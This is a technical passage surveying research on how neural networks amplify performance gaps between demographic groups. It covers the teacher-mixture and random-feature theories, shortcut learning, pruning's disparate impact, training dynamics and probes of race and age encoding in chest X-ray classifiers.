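In the teacher-mixture model, joint training often helps the smaller group, but it can still widen the gap between the groups. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, measure this by comparing a joint model f with two models, f₁ and f₂, that each learn from one group. If Eₐ(f) is the average test error of model f on group a, then

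EDD = | E₂(f₂) − E₁(f₁) |

ODD = | E₂(f) − E₁(f) |

ADD = ODD / EDD

The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the gap between the separate models, and the observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the gap within the joint model. Bias is amplified when ADD, the ratio of ODD to EDD, is above 1.

Suppose the separate models have errors of 0.30 and 0.40, so the EDD is 0.10. The joint model has errors of 0.20 and 0.35, so the ODD is 0.15 and the ADD, the ratio of the two, is 1.5. The joint model amplifies the bias but has lower error for both groups, so a high ADD is not by itself a reason to split the data. The ADD can also be very large when the separate models have almost the same error, even if the joint model's gap is small.

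The EDD may depend on the architecture of the separate models as well as on the data, because a group that is hard for one architecture may be easier for another. Subramonian and colleagues' description of the EDD as the bias in the data alone therefore seems too strong.

Subramonian and colleagues study the effect of model size in a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. The second layer learns by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights. Model size is the number of trainable weights. The groups have equal numbers of examples but differ in spread and in their true rules.

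The test error of such a model peaks when it has as many trainable weights as training examples. At that size it can only just fit every training label, including the noise, and doing so takes extreme weights. The simulations used 400 examples, 200 from each group, so the separate models reach their peak at 200 weights and the joint model at 400. With more than 400 input features, the ADD therefore dips below 1 near 200 weights, peaks near 400, and levels off above 1 in larger models. With fewer features than examples, the joint gap shrinks as the model grows but levels off above zero. With almost as many features as examples, or slightly more, the joint gap grows with the model, and the ADD ends up far above 1. Whether a larger model is fairer thus depends on the number of features per example, even when the groups are balanced.

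Regularisation with the penalty λ has a similar effect to stopping training early, because both keep the weights small. Subramonian and colleagues treat training for a time t as roughly equivalent to a penalty of 1/t. With a large penalty or short training, the ADD is close to 1 for models of every size. As the penalty falls or training continues, the ADD rises above 1 in models with more weights than examples and falls below 1 in smaller ones, levelling off in both cases. In models with about as many weights as examples, it first falls and then rises, so some intermediate penalty or stopping time may give the least amplification.

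The researchers also trained a small image network on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colours were random and the groups equal in size, but the researchers flipped 5 per cent of the training labels for red digits and 25 per cent for green ones. During 80 training steps, the gap between the groups became much larger with separate networks than with a joint network, as the theory predicts. The cleaner red examples helped the joint network learn a rule that also worked for green digits. In another test, both groups had equal label noise, and widening the network's last hidden layer reduced the joint network's gap until it levelled off. The theory had predicted this too, but the gap between the separate networks did not shrink in the same way.

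### Easy groups and hard groups

Amplification on balanced data was first seen in experiments with real images. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) combined an easy task with a hard one, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of animals and objects. In one version, the easy task was telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard task was telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The network had to assign flowers and medium-sized mammals to one class, and aquatic mammals and carnivores to the other. The images for each task formed a group, with equal numbers of images in the two groups and no link between group and class.

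ResNet-18, a standard image network, eventually classified every training image in both groups correctly. But on new images, it was less accurate on the hard group than a network trained on that group alone. Across 30 such combinations, Bell and Sagun estimated an amplification factor of 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much older and smaller network. The ResNet-18 estimate is uncertain, since it is only 0.19 above 1 and its margin of error is 0.12. LeNet's low factor is not a strong reason to prefer it, because the simpler networks had poor accuracy overall, perhaps on both easy and hard groups.

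Bell and Sagun attribute the amplification to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. But a group can be easy for one network and hard for another. The distance between the average images of two classes explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in how well ResNet-18 separated them. Inspecting a dataset is therefore a poor way to predict which group will be hard for a network.

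The theory of Subramonian and colleagues reproduces the basic finding that balanced groups can still end up with an amplified gap, but it fits the details less well. In the theory, amplification in large models grows during training and then stays high, so stopping early should help. In ResNet-18, the amplification factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then declined to just above 1, so stopping early could mean stopping when amplification is near its highest. The penalty on large weights is also important in the theory, but Bell and Sagun found that it made next to no difference. Widening ResNet-18 brought the factor close to 1, which the theory allows only in some conditions. A different penalty, on how sharply the network's output changes when the image changes slightly, pushed the factor below 1.

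The effect also appeared in photographs of people. Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to estimate age on FairFace, a set of faces with race labels from annotators. They gave every racial group the same number of images and distribution of ages. In all but one comparison, the gap between Black-labelled faces and the others was larger with one network trained on all groups than with separate networks for each group. For white-labelled faces, the gaps were smaller with the joint network. A similar test on household objects from Dollar Street, which contains photographs from homes with different incomes, found amplified gaps for the poorest quarter of households. That evidence is weaker because the groups contained different mixes of objects and the network was pretrained on another image collection.

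Bell and Sagun narrowed the gap in FairFace by deliberately unbalancing the data. They added the Black-labelled images they had earlier left out, making that group about 1.6 times as large as each of the others, and this reduced its gap with every other group. Showing the group's existing images twice as often also helped, but less.

### Large models that memorise the exceptions

In those experiments the class was equally common in both groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where most blond people are women, so a network can use sex as a shortcut. Their groups are combinations of label and sex, and the smallest is blond men. They gave each group the same total weight in the loss.

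With reweighting, the smallest network had an error rate of 25.6 per cent on its worst-served group. This rose above 60 per cent as the networks grew large enough to fit every training example, even though the average error fell. Without reweighting, networks of every size did badly on the worst-served group.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this with a simulation of 3,000 examples. In 90 per cent of them a shortcut matches the label, and the shortcut is much clearer than the core features. A model that relies on the shortcut gets the other 300 examples wrong and has to memorise them. The best rule based on the core features alone would misclassify about 16 per cent of all examples, so a model that relied on it would have to memorise about 480. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but the one using the shortcut memorises less and so needs smaller weights, which training tends to favour.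 That model fails on new examples where the shortcut is wrong. If the shortcut matches the label only half the time, a model that relies on it has to memorise 1,500 examples, so using the core features requires less memorisation. In the simulation, larger models became better for the worst group once the data was balanced in this way.

This also explains why the reweighting stopped working. Once a large model can fit every example, multiplying some of the losses by a constant no longer changes the solution that training moves towards, but removing examples does. When Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA down to equal groups, keeping 3.4 per cent of the images, a large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, and its average error was about the same as that of the best small network trained on the full data. Their proof is narrower than these experiments because it requires the shortcut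 to be right for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples.

Subramonian and colleagues also find that a minority group's error can remain higher however large the model gets, but their result is only loosely related because their minority has extra features that help determine its labels, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' shortcut misleads the model on the minority. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) is closer to the shortcut case. It proves that, in ordinary regression, relying on a spurious correlation can improve predictions on data that resembles the training data, much as the artificial marker improved average accuracy on the synthetic brains.

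### Making a trained model smaller

Developers often shrink a trained network by pruning, which sets its smallest weights to zero. This can remove most of the weights with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) warns that a stable average can hide large changes for particular subgroups. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured such changes in a ResNet-18 that classified people in photographs by ethnicity. White people made up 42 per cent of the data, and accuracy for them stayed the same or rose as the researchers pruned more weights. For the category "Others", which made up 7 per cent, accuracy started lower and fell sharply.

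Pruning moves the network's weights some distance D away from the values that training found. Tran and colleagues show that the resulting increase in a group's loss is at most about

slope × D + ½ × curvature × D²

where the slope and curvature describe how that group's loss changes around the trained weights. Smaller groups tend to have steeper slopes. In the hospital with 800 and 200 patients, training stops when the slope of the overall loss is zero, so 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₂ = 0, where g₁ and g₂ are the slopes for the two groups. Group 2's slope is therefore four times as steep as group 1's, in the opposite direction, unless both are zero. The curvature tends to be greater for groups with more errors and more people near the decision boundary. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it can't establish that a particular group will lose more, but the limit is higher for the groups that lost most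 in the experiment.

A pruned network may also inherit an accuracy gap between groups from the original network. *Balancing Act* (2023) separates the inherited gap from any change caused by pruning by comparing each group's accuracy before and after pruning. By this measure, pruning has no disparate impact if every group loses the same number of percentage points, even if the groups were unequal from the start.

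### Is bias a data problem?

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that a model's bias depends on design choices as well as on its dataset, and that changing those choices can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. She calls the idea that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset "a surprisingly sticky belief". One of her examples of a design choice is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that it reduced accuracy much more for under-represented groups. A gender classifier trained this way was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones.

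The evidence supports her first point. Pruning widened the gap on UTKFace without any change to the photographs, and changing only the network's size more than doubled the worst-group error on CelebA. In each case, though, the design choice acted on a difference already in the data, such as a small group, a hard group or a shortcut. In the teacher-mixture model, accuracy is the same for two groups that have equal size and spread and mirror-image positions. The data and the design jointly determine the gap, so assigning a percentage of it to each makes little sense.

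The evidence for her point about cheaper remedies is mixed. Tran and colleagues greatly reduced the harm from pruning by adding a penalty to the training loss, and Bell and Sagun's penalty on sharp changes reduced amplification without new images. But the most effective remedy in the FairFace experiment was more data for the group on which the model performed badly, and the best result on CelebA came from changing which images the network was trained on.

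*Bias in the Machine?*, a paper on AI ethics, summarises Hooker's further argument that repairing a dataset requires knowing in advance which attributes matter and having complete labels for them. Some design remedies face the same obstacle. The reweighting that Sagawa and colleagues tested needs a group label for every training example, and checking whether any remedy has narrowed a gap requires group labels in the test data.

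### What linear and random-feature models leave out

The student in the teacher-mixture model applies the same weights to everybody, so those weights are a compromise between the groups. Information about the group can shift the student's threshold, but it can't change how much each measurement counts. A deep network can make a measurement count differently in each group, such as heart width in women and men. The calculations in which each group has its own rule may therefore exaggerate the conflict between groups in a deep network that has enough data on both. The effects of scarce data and unequal spread seem more likely to carry over to deep networks, since a flexible network also needs examples to learn from.

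The random-feature model also has a fixed first layer and no nonlinear steps, so the number of its features can vary, but training cannot improve them. The model therefore can't reproduce the feedback that turned a faint response to the group into a clear one in the hospital example, or a network's failure to develop good features for a rare group. Subramonian and colleagues cite work showing that random-feature models often can't learn even a single ReLU neuron, one of the basic nonlinear units of ordinary deep networks.

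Both theories also assume data much simpler than X-rays. The teacher-mixture model ignores all correlations between measurements except those that come from the two clouds. Subramonian and colleagues allow more varied shapes, but they assume that the groups vary along the same directions, even if by different amounts. A disease that shows up in different parts of the image in women and men would not fit this assumption well.

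## What a network learns first, and what it keeps

The equations of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues describe a classifier that has finished training. Developers often stop earlier, to save computing time or avoid overfitting, and at that point the network may work better for a different group than it would at the end of training.

### Why strong, simple features come first

Consider a classifier that predicts a label y, coded as +1 or −1, from a weighted sum of features. Suppose the features average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, the weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared error in small steps of size η. After a training time t, the weight on feature k is

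wₖ(t) = (cₖ/λₖ)(1 − e^(−ηλₖt))

Here λₖ is the variance of the feature, and cₖ is the average of the product of the feature and the label, which measures how closely the two are related. The exponential rate depends on λₖ but not on cₖ. Each weight gets 63 per cent of the way to its final value in time 1/(ηλₖ). If one feature has 100 times the variance of another, its weight reaches that point 100 times sooner, even if the feature predicts the label less well.

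Models with several layers can learn features in the same order, in distinct stages. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a simplified version of the attention layers in language models learned one feature at a time, strongest first. The loss fell in abrupt steps, with plateaus between them.

The order in which a network learns patterns depends on their complexity as well as their strength. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models train and not only the finished models, describes experiments by Refinetti and others. Their networks first learned differences between the average inputs of the classes, then differences in how pairs of measurements vary together, and only later subtler patterns. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that researchers have found this order in both image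 classification and next-word prediction.

A group marker is often both strong and simple. Sex changes the average chest X-ray over a large area, and every training image contains evidence of it. A small patch of fluid changes few pixels, varies in location, and appears only in patients who are ill. *Position* raises the possibility that networks favor frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that frequent patterns just tend to be simple. Either way, a network is likely to learn to detect sex before it learns to detect a rare or faint sign of disease.

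### How the favoured group changes during training

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) worked out the order of learning for the teacher-mixture model, with its two overlapping clouds of people and a true rule for each. Their student is a linear classifier without a threshold, trained to minimise the squared error on a stream of examples, each used once. When the number of measurements, d, is large, a few equations with exact solutions describe the student's progress. One unit of time in these equations corresponds to d examples.

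They start with a shortcut. Both groups have the same size, spread and true rule, but the clouds have different centres, and a person's cloud predicts their label in 90 per cent of cases. Let v be the squared distance from each centre to the midpoint between them, and Δ the spread within each cloud. The data has a variance of v + Δ along the line that joins the centres, and Δ in every other direction. The timescales therefore have the same form as before:

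shortcut: 1/(η(v + Δ))

true rule: 1/(ηΔ)

With η = 0.5, v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, learning the shortcut takes about 0.12 examples per measurement, and learning the true rule takes about 20. If each person has 1,000 measurements, that is about 120 examples for the shortcut and 20,000 for the true rule.

The student's weights first align almost perfectly with the shortcut, then turn towards the true rule and end up close to it. According to the formulas, however, its weight on the shortcut levels off early and never goes back down. The student stops following the shortcut because its other weights keep growing, until the whole set is about five times as large as it was when the shortcut dominated.

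If the groups differ, the student can favour one, then the other, then the first again. In one example from Jain and colleagues, the larger group supplies 75 per cent of the data and has a spread of 0.1, and 67 per cent of its labels are positive. The smaller group has a spread of 0.5, and 56 per cent of its labels are positive.

Label imbalance within the groups drives the first phase. The student has learned only to tell the two groups apart, and without a threshold it has to give them opposite answers. The larger and more imbalanced group has more influence on which group gets which answer. If the student predicted "yes" for everyone in the larger group and "no" for everyone in the smaller one, it would be right for 67 per cent of the larger group and 44 per cent of the smaller.

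In the second phase, the student begins to learn the true rules, and the loss falls faster in the smaller group because that group has the greater spread. Its members have larger measurements, so even small weights produce outputs close to the targets of +1 and −1. When the clouds share a centre and the rules are similar, the ratio of the two losses' early rates of decrease is about √Δ₊/√Δ₋. For spreads of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss falls about 2.2 times as fast in the wider group.

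Group size matters most in the third phase. As the weights keep growing, they become too large for the wider group, whose loss rises again, while the narrower group's loss continues to fall. The two groups' rules also pull the student in different directions, and the strength of each pull is the group's share of the data times the square root of its spread. If ρ is the share of group +, the student ends up closer to that group's rule when

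ρ√Δ₊ > (1 − ρ)√Δ₋

In the example, the larger group's score is 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.24 and the smaller group's is 0.25 × 0.71 = 0.18, so the larger group again has the higher score at the end.

The formula also gives the group sizes at which neither group has an advantage. Suppose √Δ is 1 in one group and 0.2 in the other. If the group with the weaker signal makes up a share s of the data, parity requires 0.2s = 1 − s, so s = 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent. With groups of equal size, the student would strongly favour the one with the stronger signal.

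The final-preference formula assumes small training steps and two rules that differ. If the rules are identical, the student lines up equally well with both. Large steps add noise that hurts the wider group more. With a single group and η = 0.1, this noise raises the final loss by about 5 per cent for a spread of 1, but by only 0.5 per cent for a spread of 0.1. A penalty on large weights favours the wider group, because small weights suit it. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, adding such a penalty reversed the final preference.

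Most of these results concern the loss, which can behave differently from accuracy. When the clouds share a centre, the linear student's classifications depend only on the direction of its weights, and its alignment with each of the two rules grows in step. The same group is therefore more accurate throughout training, even if the losses cross. In other settings, the more accurate group can change. When Jain and colleagues trained small networks with a hidden layer on artificial data with separate clouds, the groups' error rates crossed twice, as the three phases would suggest.

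### Tests on images

Jain and colleagues next trained a network with 200 hidden units to detect whether handwritten digits from MNIST had been rotated. The digits 0–4 formed one group and 5–9 the other, and each group had its own angle of rotation. In one test, they multiplied the pixel values of the larger group by 0.2, so the smaller group, with 10 per cent of the data, had the stronger signal. The formula gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for the small, strong group and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the large, weak one. As predicted, the network favoured the small group first and the large one later. When 30 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other were rotated, so that labels were unbalanced within each group, an additional early phase appeared.

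The CIFAR10 experiment used small photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers put four classes in each group and treated average brightness as the counterpart of spread. The dimmer group needed a larger share of the data to reach the same loss as the brighter one. When the dimmer group made up 80 per cent of the data, the network favoured the brighter group first and the dimmer one later. Changing the groups' shares made almost no difference until late in training, so a developer who tested rebalancing in short trial runs could wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

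The third test is closer to practice but provides weaker evidence. Jain and colleagues trained only a new final layer on a pretrained ResNet-18, using CelebA's portraits. For three pairs of attributes, the group that was classified more accurately changed during training, but for several other pairs it did not. In one of the three, the task was to predict whether a person looks young, and the groups were defined by blond hair. Because the features were fixed, the experiment also can't show the order in which a deep network develops them.

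### Why greater spread can help or hurt

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that, in the teacher-mixture model, a compact group needs fewer examples. Jain and colleagues studied the same model under different conditions, and in their formula, the group with the greater spread has the advantage.

| | Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, calculations on spread | Jain and colleagues, shared centre |
|---|---|---|
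| Training data | A fixed set with half as many examples as measurements | A continuing stream of new examples |
| True rules | Identical | Similar but not identical |
| Group and label | Correlated | Unrelated |
| Loss used in training | Cross-entropy, with a penalty on large weights | Squared error |
| Measure of bias | Ratio of accuracies | Difference in loss |
| Better-served group at equal sizes | The more compact one | The more spread-out one |

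In the static calculations, the compact group does better because group membership alone predicts most of its labels. The first phase of Jain and colleagues' model shows the same effect. With enough data, the student stops relying on group membership alone. If it must then compromise between two different rules, the group with the larger measurements influences the result more.

In both models, each person's measurements determine their label exactly, so spread is not noise. A group with more spread has more people far from the boundary. The advice for drug trials therefore depends on what limits the classifier. Trials more often have few patients and many measurements, and in that case the static result is the better guide, so the group that varies more needs more patients. The other formula applies when data is plentiful and the groups follow different rules.

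### A shortcut that delays the core feature

Jain and colleagues' linear student overcomes its shortcut because the true rule is a weighted sum that it can learn directly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network that must build its core feature from the inputs. An example is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two entries differ and negative if they match, a pattern known as XOR ("exclusive or"). The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, which form the minority. The other entries are noise.

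Neither of the first two entries predicts the label by itself, and each has the same average in both classes. The classes differ only in how the two entries relate to each other, so XOR is a pattern of the second kind in Refinetti's order, while the shortcut is a difference in averages. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise.

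At the start, the weights on the shortcut and on XOR can both grow exponentially, but the shortcut's head start is larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of entries. That factor is about 10 for 100 entries and about 100 for 10,000. The network's answers soon depend on the shortcut alone.

Learning of the core feature then stalls, for much the same reason that the marker in the hospital example stopped being useful once R − Y reached zero. An example's influence on the next training step is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where the margin m is large and positive when the network is confidently right. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has given nearly all examples a large margin, those examples contribute little to learning XOR, and the minority examples that still contribute are too few to make up for it.

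LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority and zero on the minority as d grows. This happens even if training lasts about as long as a network would need to learn XOR with no shortcut in the data. The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as d grows. It also covers only training of about that length, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later.

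In real datasets, the minority is usually a fixed share of the data. The first part of the proof still applies then, so the network still learns the shortcut first. LaBonte and Muthukumar study what happens afterwards with simulations and a calculation for a single idealised neuron.

In the calculation, the shortcut grows until the neuron's confidence matches how often the shortcut is right. If the minority is 10 per cent of the data, the margin stops at ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, which corresponds to 90 per cent confidence. At that point, the majority examples push the shortcut up exactly as hard as the minority examples push it down. Both kinds of example still push towards XOR, whose weight grows at a rate of

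2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is 0.40 for a minority of 10 per cent, 0.09 for 1 per cent and 0.014 for 0.1 per cent. If the weight on XOR starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of time with a 10 per cent minority, 59 with 1 per cent and 400 with 0.1 per cent. A network trained for a fixed time might therefore learn the core feature if the minority is 10 per cent of the data but miss it if the minority is 1 per cent.

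Whole networks probably take longer than these times. In a simulation with 100 entries and a minority of 10 per cent, the core feature remained heavily suppressed. With larger minorities, the weights on the shortcut grew and then shrank, and several of the network's ten neurons learned XOR at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly.

The amount of data can also affect whether a network moves beyond a shortcut. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing the labels into as short a message as possible. The message contains a rule and corrections for its errors. Suppose a core feature is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes 0.47 bits per example, so the core feature gives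 a shorter message after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, corrections take only 0.08 bits per example, and the core feature gives a shorter message only after about 12,400 examples.

On a partly artificial benchmark, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data in the order this theory predicts. However, Kasetty and colleagues also identify conditions in which a small dataset is safer, because it prevents a network from learning complex cues that are unreliable.

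### What stays in the network

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the networks kept the shortcut after learning XOR. Some neurons had large weights on XOR and small weights on the shortcut, and the rest had the reverse. More neurons were devoted to XOR when the minority was larger. The simulations used very small networks, and the theorem doesn't cover these observations.

If larger networks behave the same way, a probe could still find a group marker in a network that predicts well for everyone. The separation between shortcut neurons and the others would also help explain why retraining only the last layer can work, since that layer could reduce the shortcut neurons' influence without disturbing the rest.

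A network can also learn a core feature that has no visible effect on its predictions. Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pairs of joined images. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the photograph was replaced. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest components of networks trained on this task, rather than their predictions, and found that the networks had learned information from the photographs. Testing only a network's predictions can therefore underestimate what it has learned.

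### Early errors as a sign of group membership

A network that relies on a shortcut early in training makes most of its mistakes on examples that contradict the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, studied early training on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. In its training set, 95 per cent of the birds appear on the matching background. The researchers showed a ResNet-50 the background and the bird separately during training, and its outputs settled much faster for the background than for the bird.

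They also prove, for a simplified network, that the shortcut dominates early on if

shortcut strength × (2 × majority share − 1) > core strength

With a majority of 95 per cent, the shortcut has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, but with a majority of 60 per cent it has to be five times as strong. If the shortcut is that strong, there is an early period in training when the loss is worse than chance for minority examples and better than chance for majority ones. The proof treats the network's features as nearly fixed during training, so it explains the order in which features are learned better than it predicts when they are learned.

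Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well these early mistakes can be used to identify the minority without recorded group membership. In a set of 1,000 examples with 50 from the minority, a network that follows the shortcut 98 per cent of the time misclassifies 49 minority examples (98 per cent) and 19 majority examples (2 per cent). The minority therefore makes up 49 of the 68 errors, or about 72 per cent, which is 14 times its share of the data.

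The list becomes less useful if the minority is smaller or the network has begun to learn the core feature. With the same error rates and a minority of 1 per cent, only a third of the errors are minority cases. With a minority of 5 per cent whose error rate has fallen to 30 per cent, 44 per cent of the errors are minority cases. Stopping training too early also makes the list less useful, because the errors of a network that hasn't yet learned the shortcut are only weakly related to group membership. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first phase of their analysis gives a minimum training time for methods that use early errors.

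Garg and colleagues built a classifier that repeatedly sends the examples it gets wrong to a "hard" branch. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82 per cent of the land birds on water and 74 per cent of the water birds on land. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, they received 73 per cent of the blond men. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions, the hard branch received only 47 per cent of the benign lesions without a patch.

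A hard branch can contain most of a minority and still consist mainly of other examples. The easy branch kept 92 per cent of land birds on land, but in the training set these outnumber land birds on water by 19 to 1. At that ratio, the hard branch could contain as many as seven land birds on land for every four on water. Garg and colleagues warn that severe class imbalance can overwhelm the signal in this way, and that the method fails if the minority's features are easy to learn.

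Fazla and Hashemi point out a related problem with selecting training data by difficulty. Many selection methods score each example by its loss during training. If a shortcut dominates the loss, an ordinary bird on the wrong background scores higher than an unusual bird on the right one, so the score mostly reflects the background.

Demographic markers are often much weaker shortcuts than these backgrounds. In the hospital example, fewer than half the patients in each group are ill, so a network that had learned only the marker would classify everyone as healthy. Its errors would be the 140 ill patients. Group 2 makes up 43 per cent of them and 20 per cent of all patients, so the list of early errors would identify who was ill much better than who belonged to group 2.

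## When the network uses group information in its predictions

A disease detector can encode a patient's sex or race without its last layer using that information. Before blaming the encoding for unequal treatment, a researcher has to show that the representation Z encodes the group, that the risk score R depends on this information, and that the dependence makes predictions worse for some group. A probe is enough to show encoding. To show dependence, the researcher has to change the group information while keeping the signs of disease fixed, and check whether the scores change. To show harm, they have to compare the groups' error rates on reliable labels, then check that the gap shrinks when the network relies less on the group information, since a gap can have other causes.

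In the hospital with base rates of 10 and 30 per cent, a network can use group information without doing harm. Suppose an X-ray has a faint shadow that is four times as common in ill patients as in well ones, in both groups. Seeing the shadow raises the estimated risk from 10 to 31 per cent for a patient in group 1, and from 30 to 63 per cent for a patient in group 2. A network that cannot tell the groups apart gives both patients a risk of about 39 per cent.

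At a threshold of 50 per cent, a network that uses group information flags the patient in group 2 but not the one in group 1, although their X-rays show the same shadow. Over many such patients, it detects more of the illness in group 2 but also raises more false alarms there, so it violates equalized odds. If the base rates are real, these scores are still the most accurate available, and 37 per cent of the extra flags are false alarms. If group 2's higher rate came only from one hospital's referral habits, and its true rate in the next town is 10 per cent, 69 per cent of the extra flags in that town are false alarms.

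### Why a probe could not settle the matter

Much of the concern about harm goes back to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which found that chest X-ray classifiers wrongly labelled Black patients healthy more often than other patients. Gichoya and colleagues' finding that networks can recognise race in X-rays seemed to help explain this disparity.

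In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined whether networks use group information in their predictions. They trained networks on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR and focused on two labels: "no finding", for X-rays with no recorded disease, and pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They used one threshold for all patients, chosen so that 20 per cent of patients without a label would wrongly receive it. For "no finding", this error means that an ill patient is declared healthy.

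Black patients in these collections are younger on average than white patients, by several years in CheXpert, and fewer of them have an effusion. Glocker and colleagues therefore also drew new test sets from the same patients, in which the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and the same share of ill people.

| | White, original test set | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
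|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients declared healthy, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Ill patients declared healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling removed nearly all of the gap in wrong all-clears but left the gap in detected effusions unchanged. In another test, networks trained on one collection and tested on the other had similar gaps to networks trained and tested on a single collection. This also suggests that the make-up of the test patients matters more than any peculiarity of the training data. Although resampling helps explain the gap in wrong all-clears, the networks still gave ill Black patients a wrong all-clear more often among the patients the hospitals actually had.

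Glocker and colleagues then probed the CheXpert networks for race. On the network trained on all patients, the probes' AUROCs were 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. The range was 0.77 to 0.79 both on a network trained only on white patients and on one trained on everyday photographs instead of X-rays. On a network with random weights, it was 0.67 to 0.75. Training on the diagnoses of a racially mixed population had therefore added almost no information about race that the probes could detect.

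A higher probe score would not have proved that the network uses group information either. Suppose Z has two independent, normally distributed entries, z₁ and z₂, with equal variance. A patient is ill if z₁ + z₂ is above zero, and belongs to group 2 if z₁ − z₂ is above zero. A probe can identify the group perfectly from these entries, and the last layer gives weight to both. But the sum and the difference are independent, so the disease score, z₁ + z₂, contains no information about the group. Glocker and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes, and conclude that a positive probe result is necessary but not sufficient for use.

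They next trained a multitask network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUROCs for diagnosis were about the same as the original network's, which suggests that knowing a patient's race didn't help with the diagnosis. The similarity probably isn't because the original network had already learned to identify race, since a probe on that network predicted race with an AUROC about 0.17 lower, on average, than the multitask network's.

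The multitask network's error rates make this result less reassuring. On MIMIC-CXR, the gap between white and Black patients in the share of effusions detected grew from 5 to 12 percentage points, and the gap in the false alarm rate grew from 7 to 12. So the stronger encoding may have changed who received which diagnosis, even though overall accuracy stayed the same. The confidence intervals account only for the choice of test patients, so the change could also be due to chance variation in a single training run.

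In their last test, Glocker and colleagues examined the representations directly, using principal component analysis to reduce the 1,024 numbers in Z to the few directions along which patients differ most. In the ordinary network, the first direction separated ill patients from well ones, with no visible pattern for sex or race. In the multitask network, patients differed mainly by sex along the first direction, by disease along the second, and by race along the third and fourth. This suggests that the multitask network represents disease separately from sex and race, but the method always returns perpendicular directions, and a weak link between race and disease would be hard to see in a scatter plot. Statistical tests did find that the scores for effusion were distributed differently in Black patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but did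 not rule it out.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes age

A more direct test is to strengthen or weaken the encoding and see whether the fairness gap follows. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this by giving a disease detector a second output that predicts the patient's age. Both outputs share the same earlier layers, whose settings change at each training step by

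−η(∇L_disease + κ∇L_age)

where η is the step size and each ∇L is the slope of that output's loss. If κ is zero, only the disease affects the shared layers. A positive κ makes them encode age more strongly, and a negative κ reverses the age signal, so that they lose information about age. With 25 values of κ and five random starting points, Brown and colleagues obtained 125 networks from one dataset. They then checked whether the networks that encoded age more strongly were also less fair, with fairness measured by how fast the true-positive and false-positive rates change with age.

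The experiments used a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, in which patients with an effusion are about three years older on average than those without. They also used a biased version that left out mainly older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one, and a balanced version with similar ages in both classes.

| Training data | Average age difference, ill minus well | AUROC for effusion with κ = 0 | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
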